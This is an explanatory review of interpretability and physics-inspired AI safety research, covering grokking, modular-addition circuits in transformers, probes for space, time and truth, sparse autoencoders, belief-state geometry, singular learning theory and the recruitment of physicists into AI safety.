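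## Tegmark's MIT group and interpretability

Max Tegmark's group at MIT analyzed networks small enough to understand almost completely, then looked for the same structures in language models with billions of parameters. Its papers are therefore a good test of Casper's complaint that interpretability research on toy problems rarely leads to anything useful in real systems. Several of the structures appeared in large models, but it is less clear how much the models rely on them.

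### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks learning arithmetic first memorised their training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on unseen ones. Long afterwards, the networks' accuracy on unseen examples unexpectedly rose sharply, a delayed jump the researchers called grokking.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, tried to explain it with an effective theory, a physicist's term for a description that keeps a few important quantities and ignores the rest. In their toy network, each number i has an adjustable list of coordinates, E<sub>i</sub>, which starts out random. To add two numbers, the network adds their coordinates and passes the result to a decoder, an ordinary MLP, which has to produce the answer. At the start, the network has no information that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It can still come to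 generalise:

1. Suppose the training list includes both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. The decoder has to give 8 for both. If it never gives the same answer for two different inputs, then E<sub>3</sub> + E<sub>5</sub> must equal E<sub>2</sub> + E<sub>6</sub>, so the four points form a parallelogram.
2. Every such pair of sums adds another equation. With enough of them, the only arrangement left is a row of evenly spaced points on a line.
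3. On that line, E<sub>5</sub> + E<sub>9</sub> equals E<sub>6</sub> + E<sub>8</sub>. A network that has seen 6 + 8 therefore gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

The theory replaces the network's real loss with a simpler one that leaves out the decoder. This loss is the average of |E<sub>i</sub> + E<sub>j</sub> − E<sub>m</sub> − E<sub>n</sub>|<sup>2</sup> over the parallelograms that the training list implies, divided by the total squared length of the coordinates. For the numbers 0 to 9, which have 55 different sums, the theory predicts that the line becomes the likely outcome once the list contains about 40 percent of them, or 22 sums. Trained networks changed behaviour at about the same point. The theory also correctly predicts that grokking comes sooner with more data, but the predicted times matched the measured ones only roughly, perhaps because the theory has no decoder.

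This explains why the network generalises, but not why it does so late. To explain the delay, Liu and colleagues varied the training settings and drew a phase diagram, like a physicist's chart of where water is ice, liquid or steam. Its four phases were comprehension, grokking, memorisation and confusion. In the confusion phase, the network fails to learn even the training list. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, and better settings removed the delay.

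Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. If the weights are too small, the network cannot fit even its training examples. Above a certain size it fits them easily, but it does well on new examples only in a narrow band of sizes, which they called the Goldilocks zone. A network whose weights start too large soon fits its training examples, and the remaining error is then too small to change the weights much. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can gradually move the network towards the zone, as can side effects of the training procedure. When weight decay alone shrinks the weights, the wait is roughly ln(w<sub>0</sub>/w<sub>c</sub>)/γ, where w<sub>0</sub> is the starting size, w<sub>c</sub> the right size and γ the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay should therefore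 double the wait, and in a toy experiment the delay grew this way.

They then deliberately induced grokking outside arithmetic. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the usual size. That network fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps but did not begin to generalise until about step 1,000. A network that predicted a property of molecules behaved similarly, even with no weight decay. The effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic, and with larger datasets it faded or became impossible to produce. They conceded that the procedure "seems a bit artificial". *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) accepts the mechanism as plausible but calls the requirement of a spherical Goldilocks zone too stringent.

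*Omnigrok* implies that grokking should be unusual in models trained with standard settings on a great deal of data, as most language models are. The delay in generalization was therefore mostly a feature of toy models. The orderly arrangement of numbers that appeared with it remained a subject of research for longer.

### Adding on a clock face

When a model learns addition that wraps around, as hours on a clock do, it often represents the numbers on a circle instead of a line. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues worked out how a small transformer uses that circle. On a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is an angle w of 30 degrees, the transformer would add 10 and 3 as follows.

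1. It places each number a at the angle w × a, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The coordinates of a are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the coordinates using the school formulas cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is the point at 390 degrees, which is the same as 30.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is 1, the right answer.

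The formulas in step 2 multiply one input by the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that when they held attention constant, the networks used another method.

It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of 10 and 3, of 12 and 1, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock all lie on a line through the centre, running from 15 degrees to 195. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices of a pizza. To read off the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle, which turns both 15 and 195 degrees into 30. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values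 are easy for an MLP to compute.

The pizza method multiplies the clock's score for each answer by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the distance from the centre to the midpoint between a and b. That distance is 0.97 of the radius for 12 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so a network with one circle gives the same output for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one circle left in place and 91.4 percent with three.

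The extra factor let Zhong and colleagues check which method a network was using. In the network without normal attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. As they strengthened attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching only at higher attention strengths.

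Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular arrangements, and the share was 6 to 12 percent among those with two to four layers. All of these networks had the same task, and a researcher who examined only one could easily have assumed that the others used the same method.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters that were not trained specifically for arithmetic. The models correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

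The models' internal states for numbers combined a straight line with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 47, the line gives its rough size, the circle of 10 gives the final 7, and the circle of 2 shows that it is odd. A line plus a circle makes a helix, so the researchers called the arrangement a generalised helix. It needs nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle.

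They tested whether the models use the helix by running a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal state for that number with one calculated from the helix for the right number. If the helix holds what the model needs, the right answer should become more likely. In GPT-J, inserting the complete original state for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose statistical summary by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

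They traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer.

The evidence is weaker for the middle step, where Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the MLPs use the clock's trigonometric formulas but could not isolate that calculation. The clock and pizza methods differ at this step. The pizza method also produces a circle for the sum, though with a varying radius, so finding a helix for a + b does not by itself rule it out. There is strong evidence that the models use circles for addition, but weaker evidence that they use the clock.

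The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and the statistical summary did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Another team had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb held in particular neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock could be one method among several.

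Even so, this is the best example of a finding that held beyond small networks. Researchers first saw numbers arranged in circles in networks trained only to add. They later found the same arrangement in models trained on general text, and changing it changed the models' answers.

### Maps, dates and the use objection

Most of the group's work on language models uses probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum, fitted to a model's internal activity, that predicts some property of the input. A probe can succeed even if the model ignores the property the probe predicts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) raised this objection themselves in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*.

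They collected names of places, people, works and news events, ran them through the Llama 2 models, and fitted linear probes to predict each one's location or date. The table gives the share of the variation that the probes explained for names not used to fit them.

| What the probe predicts | Names | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
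| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the information is arranged along straight directions. But a model that represented only which country each place was in could also score well, because the probe could learn where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 7 to 16 percent when the place's country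 was left out, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the map is in the model rather than learned by the probe.

To address the objection that the model might not use these representations, they looked for individual neurons that respond to place or time, and found some. In the smallest model, they fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book came out. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the dates the model predicts, but a test of one neuron on three works cannot show how much the model depends on a map or a timeline in other tasks.

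### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied the same approach to a question more relevant to safety, whether a model's internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. Earlier probes for truth had failed on simple variations such as adding the word "not", and critics suspected that they were detecting something that usually accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark wrote plain statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and their negations, then tested whether a probe fitted to one kind worked on another. In the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

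One rival explanation was that the probes detected probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" as the most likely country, although that makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these sets, so probability cannot be the whole explanation.

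They tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the model's internal state for a false statement, or subtracting it for a true one, and asking the model to label the statement. They scored the result from 0, for no effect, to 1, where the model is as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one. They first computed a direction from the city statements and their negations by taking the difference between the average states for true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified the statements about as well, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore detect a property equally accurately when only one of them has found a direction that strongly affects the model.

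The direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 at changing the model's answers, though it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. This suggests that changing a model's answer does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the result. They also noted that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", a distinction that would matter a great deal for using such a probe as a lie detector.

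### Days of the week

Researchers had often assumed that a language model stores each concept as a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that some concepts need more than one dimension, and defined when this is so. A feature counts as two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into two parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle meets this definition because its two coordinates depend on each other, so knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights.

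They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B automatically and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also formed a circle. To test whether models use such circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems in calendar arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, and intervened on the circles. They concluded that the models use the circles to calculate. They also reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, so that a late hour moves a day's position towards the next day.

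In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the claim about continuity, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They agreed that the days lie in a circle, but found almost nothing between them. When they pushed the model's state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, its output barely changed near each day and changed quickly on the way to the next. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as a phrase such as "very rainy" did.

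They then had the model predict a train's departure hour. Moving the weekday around the circle towards its neighbour barely changed the predicted hour, but an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Natural text also produced no points between the days on the circle. Gupta and colleagues mention other work from 2026 in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but did not use the circle for the calculation.

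This shows how easily a smooth curve drawn through a few points suggests intermediate values that the model does not have. It does not overturn the experiments on calendar arithmetic, which need only seven positions in the right order. Physicists will recognise the mistake as similar to extending a fitted line beyond its data, although here the missing data lay between the points.

### A negative result on sparse autoencoders

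The automatic search for circles relied on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. By 2025 they were among the most popular interpretability tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether the autoencoders outperform simpler methods on a practical task. Tegmark and Nanda were co-authors, and Nanda was the main senior author.

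The team trained probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B as the main model and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared probes built from the autoencoder's dictionary with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, regression on a statistical summary, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small MLP. They also tested four harder conditions in which recognisable concepts ought to help: very few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test questions of a different kind from the training ones.

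Reporting the best of many probes would have favoured whichever side had more of them. For most tests, the team therefore picked a method on one set of examples and used it on another, as a practitioner would, and checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the results.

The autoencoder probes did not help. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Scarce data and unequal classes produced no meaningful improvement either. With wrong labels or unfamiliar questions, the autoencoder did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. One dictionary direction scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English words and not to the idea.

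Researchers at Anthropic, including Henighan, had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result could arise from an uneven comparison. When both kinds of probe used just the last token, their autoencoder probes beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the autoencoder probes used every token, then fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

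The autoencoders had some successes. One direction revealed sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct, and it did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples, although logistic regression also led the team to the labelling errors. The team warned that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not help much with probing. The result applies to probing rather than to the whole method, which had found the circles. The study came close to the kind of test Casper had asked for, because it compared an interpretability tool with what an engineer would otherwise use.

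### Programs that a computer can check

Tegmark's larger aim, which he compared with Galileo's parabola, is to let a network learn a task and then replace it with something simple enough to check. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that does this automatically for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running internal state. MIPS converts that state into whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. It then finds the rules by symbolic regression, a search for an explicit formula that fits data, and writes them as a Python program.

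MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed, while GPT-4 solved 30. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison matters less than it did. MIPS's more lasting advantages are that it needs no human code to learn from and that its output is an ordinary program, which people already know how to test and verify.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a much more ambitious proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They argued that a computation is dangerous only if it leads to harmful actions. People could therefore describe physical, digital and social systems formally, set precise limits on what may happen in them, and refuse to act on an AI's recommendation without a proof that the action stays within those limits. The AI could remain inscrutable because people would only have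 to trust the proof. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, and expected advances in automated theorem proving and interpretability to make the approach increasingly routine.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already doubted that such proofs were feasible, in remarks that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. He argued that a proof about a real machine has to assume a theory of physics and may become irrelevant when physicists revise that theory. He also thought that any design simple enough to prove things about would need an impossible amount of computing power. His worry about physics seems weaker, since engineers rely on imperfect theories all the time. A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to define harm in a social system, and even a flawless proof would not protect people if that definition were wrong.

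In 2026, interpretability was still far from supplying the exact description of a model that a proof needs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), published in April with Michaud among its authors, describes the field as "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its researchers do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important neurons for two-digit addition with fitted formulas, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with those neurons' real values. That is a good result for an explanation, but a program that loses a quarter of the model's performance cannot replace it in a proof.

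## Physics methods brought into AI safety research

Two small research groups have tried to supply the theory that interpretability lacks by borrowing from other fields. Simplex, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, uses computational mechanics. *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes this as a sub-field of physics about predicting random processes. Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland helped start in October 2023, uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics whose main formula resembles one from thermodynamics.

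The two groups are better evidence of what physics methods can do than of what physicists can do, because some of their researchers come from other fields. Riechers is a theoretical physicist, but Shai spent more than a decade in neuroscience, according to *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, is a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He began to take deep learning seriously as a mathematician after reading Baidu's paper on scaling.

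### Belief states

Suppose a machine prints zeros and ones. In state 1 it prints 0 and moves to state 2. In state 2 it prints 1 and moves to state 3. In state 3 it prints either digit at random and returns to state 1. Someone who knows these rules but starts watching partway through cannot tell at first which state the machine is in. Their *belief state* is the set of probabilities they should assign to the three states.

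| Digits seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

To get the second row, multiply the probability of each state by the chance that it prints a 1. State 2 contributes 1/3 and moves to state 3, while state 3 contributes 1/6 and moves to state 1. Dividing both by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. In general, if η is the row of probabilities, the new row after a token x is

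η′ = ηT<sup>(x)</sup> / (ηT<sup>(x)</sup>**1**),

where each entry of T<sup>(x)</sup> is the chance that the machine prints x while moving from one given state to another, and **1** is a column of ones.

Three of the rows give even odds for the next digit but imply different things about the digits after it, so a predictor that kept only the odds for the next digit would do worse on later ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore expected a transformer to keep track of the whole belief state, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

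The team's main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each letter is only a clue to the state, so the belief never reaches a corner. The points for different letter sequences should together form a fractal.

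1. Each letter moves every point in the triangle according to the update rule. Seeing an A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one, and B and C do the same in other places.
2. A further letter squeezes those three triangles again, which makes nine, and the next letter makes 27. After ten letters there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049.
3. The same three rules apply at every step, so each small triangle contains a distorted copy of the whole pattern.

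The team trained a small transformer on only the letters of Mess3 strings. Its internal state at the last layer was a list of 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to look for a plane in that 64-dimensional space on which the points matched the predicted beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

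In Mess3, beliefs and predictions of the next letter determine each other, so the team could not use it to tell which of the two the network represents. They also used a process that generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next bit. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's internal states, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-bit predictions. The arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined internal states from all layers.

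This was a harder test than most of the scaling theories faced, because the fractal's shape isn't obvious from the training data. However, the team didn't test whether the network uses the fractal to update its predictions. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the researchers acknowledged that the belief states of natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has.

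### Belief states in language models

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), from Simplex, proposed a way round the shortage of dimensions. The team ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into single tokens. Tracking every combination of states takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about ten, even when they were large enough to use all 242. When the processes were linked so that separate tracking lost information, the networks still learned the separate version first and added dimensions gradually.

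Simplex also applied the theory to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Simplex (2025) gives the example of a network trained on tosses of 29 coins, whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30, that then has to predict a fair coin. Before the first toss, an ideal predictor gives even odds, and its expected loss is 0.69 nats. After one head, coins biased towards heads become more likely, so it raises the chance of another head to 0.66, and its expected loss on the fair coin rises to 0.74. The theory therefore predicts that the loss rises before it falls, and Simplex saw this in its experiments.

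*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that such evidence is purely synthetic, since a transformer that tracks beliefs about a toy process may not do so for language. It proposes a test in which the researcher hides a variable of known structure in ordinary-looking text. Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct search for belief-like shapes in a large model processing natural text, but the findings are preliminary.

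The best evidence from large models comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues' *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 20,000-letter strings from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' internal activity, explaining 83 to 99 percent of the variation at the best layer. Replacing the belief over the last ten letters with a different one shifted the models' predictions to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce the intended prediction.

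This experiment tests whether models use beliefs as well as whether they represent them, in models that nobody trained for the purpose. But the team chose processes that the models could predict well, and the models' final predictions were less impressive than the probe results. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that looks at only the last three to five letters. A belief also contains the odds for the next letter, so replacing it might have worked by changing those odds alone. The strings were still artificial.

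### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory concerns the many parameter settings that make a network behave in nearly the same way. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian statistics, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Near a solution, the settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε shrinks. The table shows three cases with two parameters, u and v.

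| Loss above the minimum | Shape of the low-loss region | λ | Area left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| u<sup>2</sup> + v<sup>2</sup> | Disc | 1 | 1/100 |
| (u + v)<sup>2</sup> | Strip | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| (u + v)<sup>4</sup> | Strip | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

In the strips, u can rise while v falls by the same amount without changing the loss, so the data determine only the sum u + v. A low λ therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that the data have to determine less about it.

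The link with phase transitions comes from a formula for what statisticians, following physicists, call free energy. For n training examples it is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per example. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest F, much as a material settles into the state with the lowest physical free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another, but a λ that is higher by 10. The more accurate solution wins once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. Below that number the simpler solution is the better bet, and above it the preference switches, as water changes to steam when the temperature passes boiling point.

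Real training follows a single path through the settings instead of weighing them all at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions training finds.

### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training by moving the parameters randomly near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off, and only after that did they check what the model had learned in each stage.

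| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some of its attention units came to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other units learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
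| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The method divided training into stages without prior knowledge of what the model would learn, and other training runs gave similar stages. But λ fell during the third stage, whereas it rises in the theory's standard example of a transition, and the researchers could not fully explain the fall. They had not shown that changes in λ cause changes in the model, nor did they claim that other models would develop in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, concludes that most of the evidence is retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in λ to known events after training, but nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition in advance.

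In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters and resolved its main worries about feasibility. A later test by computer scientists at UCLA suggests that Timaeus was too confident. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model learns to match brackets. They found that the usual random wandering moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained model. Restricting the movement enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the restriction.

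Ji and colleagues designed a more careful measurement and applied it to all 144 components of the model at 154 points in training. They also removed components to measure the importance of each one. Changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. Most of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, though, so this measure is not yet a good guide to which part of a network is learning something.

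### Changing a model by reweighting its data

Singular learning theory has one application to a practical problem in a larger model. This application borrows susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an outside magnetic field. Physicists can calculate this response from the material's spontaneous fluctuations, without applying a field. The equivalent for a network is how its behaviour would respond to extra weight on one training example. Researchers let the parameters fluctuate and check whether the loss on that example rises and falls with the loss on the behaviour they care about. If it does, more weight on the example should improve the behaviour.

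Patterning starts with a desired change in a model's behaviour, calculates how heavily to weight each training example to produce it, and then retrains the model. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet used the method on small networks to speed up or delay the formation of particular internal mechanisms. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers for use in reinforcement learning. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, which may be one source of chatbots' stylistic habits.

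The researchers measured this bias with a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles.

| Style of the two answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it did not get better at recognising right answers when style gave no clue. The same benchmark supplied the target and measured the improvement, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. An earlier method that uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining gained 10 to 13 points on the hardest comparisons, on a different model.

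Patterning has two advantages over a quick fix. The weights worked on smaller and larger versions of the same model without recalculation. Each weight also belongs to a particular training example, which helped the researchers trace a side effect. Accuracy had collapsed on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, and they found that a small class of training pairs caused most of the drop. Patterning relies on much the same parameter sampling as the estimates that Ji and colleagues criticised, but researchers can check whether it worked by measuring how the model behaves after retraining.

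### Programmes that recruit physicists

The AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge, a research weekend from 25 to 27 July 2025, was aimed explicitly at physicists. Apart Research, which organises such events, ran it online and at several sites with Timaeus and PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. The prizes came to $2,000 in total. Entrants could run an experiment or write a proposal, and the organisers set five groups of problems:

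- theory for interpretability, including belief states and the local learning coefficient;
- why networks generalise, and what makes them do so suddenly;
- mathematical models of the structure in data;
- limits that one can prove or estimate on how an AI system will behave, including rare disasters;
- the origins of scaling laws and the abrupt appearance of new abilities.

The organisers argued that physicists are good at combining theory with messy experiments and at knowing which details to ignore. They also warned entrants against mistaking an analogy with physics for a law, and asked which safety questions physics cannot answer. They expected most projects to make only incremental progress or add a piece of evidence about an existing idea.

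Two projects from an earlier weekend, which Simplex ran with Apart and PIBBSS in June 2024, show how such small contributions can matter. Keenan Pepper found belief states in recurrent networks, which suggested that the result did not depend on the transformer design. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solved the three-bit task perfectly without the straight-line arrangement of beliefs. The arrangement was therefore not mathematically necessary, so finding it in trained networks was a real discovery. Shai and colleagues cited both projects in their paper.

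Longer programmes usually select people for their skills, not for a physics degree. Shai and Riechers have mentored fellows at PIBBSS and MATS, where they look for people strong in mathematical modelling or machine learning engineering, according to their project description. The Institute of Physics, Britain's professional body for physicists, announced a project on AI in 2023, but Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?* describes it as a way to explore AI's opportunities and risks and to support policymakers, not as a route into research.

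The largest new employer is Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026 as Sequent. It brings together Timaeus and members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who think alignment is urgent and from engineers who want more rigour. Resolution had nearly 30 staff by the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, which Kaplan advised on recruiting physicists in 2016.

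### Whether the theory makes AI safer

Casper's complaint about toy problems applies to both groups. Their mathematics is elegant and their clearest results come from systems small enough to analyse, but neither group appears to have made any publicly used model safer. Even the work on the reward model only corrected a bias toward long answers, which is far from preventing deception or sabotage. In a report on its first four months, Timaeus itself listed among its main uncertainties whether singular learning theory was useful in deep learning at all.

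They reply that safety will need theory before the theory has had time to prove useful. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which people built and used before they understood it scientifically, sometimes with disastrous results. The comparison resembles Tegmark's argument about rockets and has a similar weakness. Thermodynamics explained how engines turn heat into work, but inspections and construction standards also did much to prevent boiler explosions.

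Hoogland and his colleagues make a better argument in the launch post for Resolution. They argue that developers who build a system far more capable than people may not get a second chance, so they need good reasons for confidence before they train it. Tests of current models are unlikely to provide that confidence, because the new system may behave differently. They also expect theory to matter more as AI does more of the research, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when somebody has to decide which automated results to trust. This explains why theory would be valuable, but not why the founders have chosen the right theories, and they concede that all their bets could fail.

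### Fewer ways to show a newcomer wrong

Machine learning gives newcomers quick feedback. For example, Chinchilla corrected the 2020 rule for model size about two years later. Both teams accepted lower loss as a measure of success.

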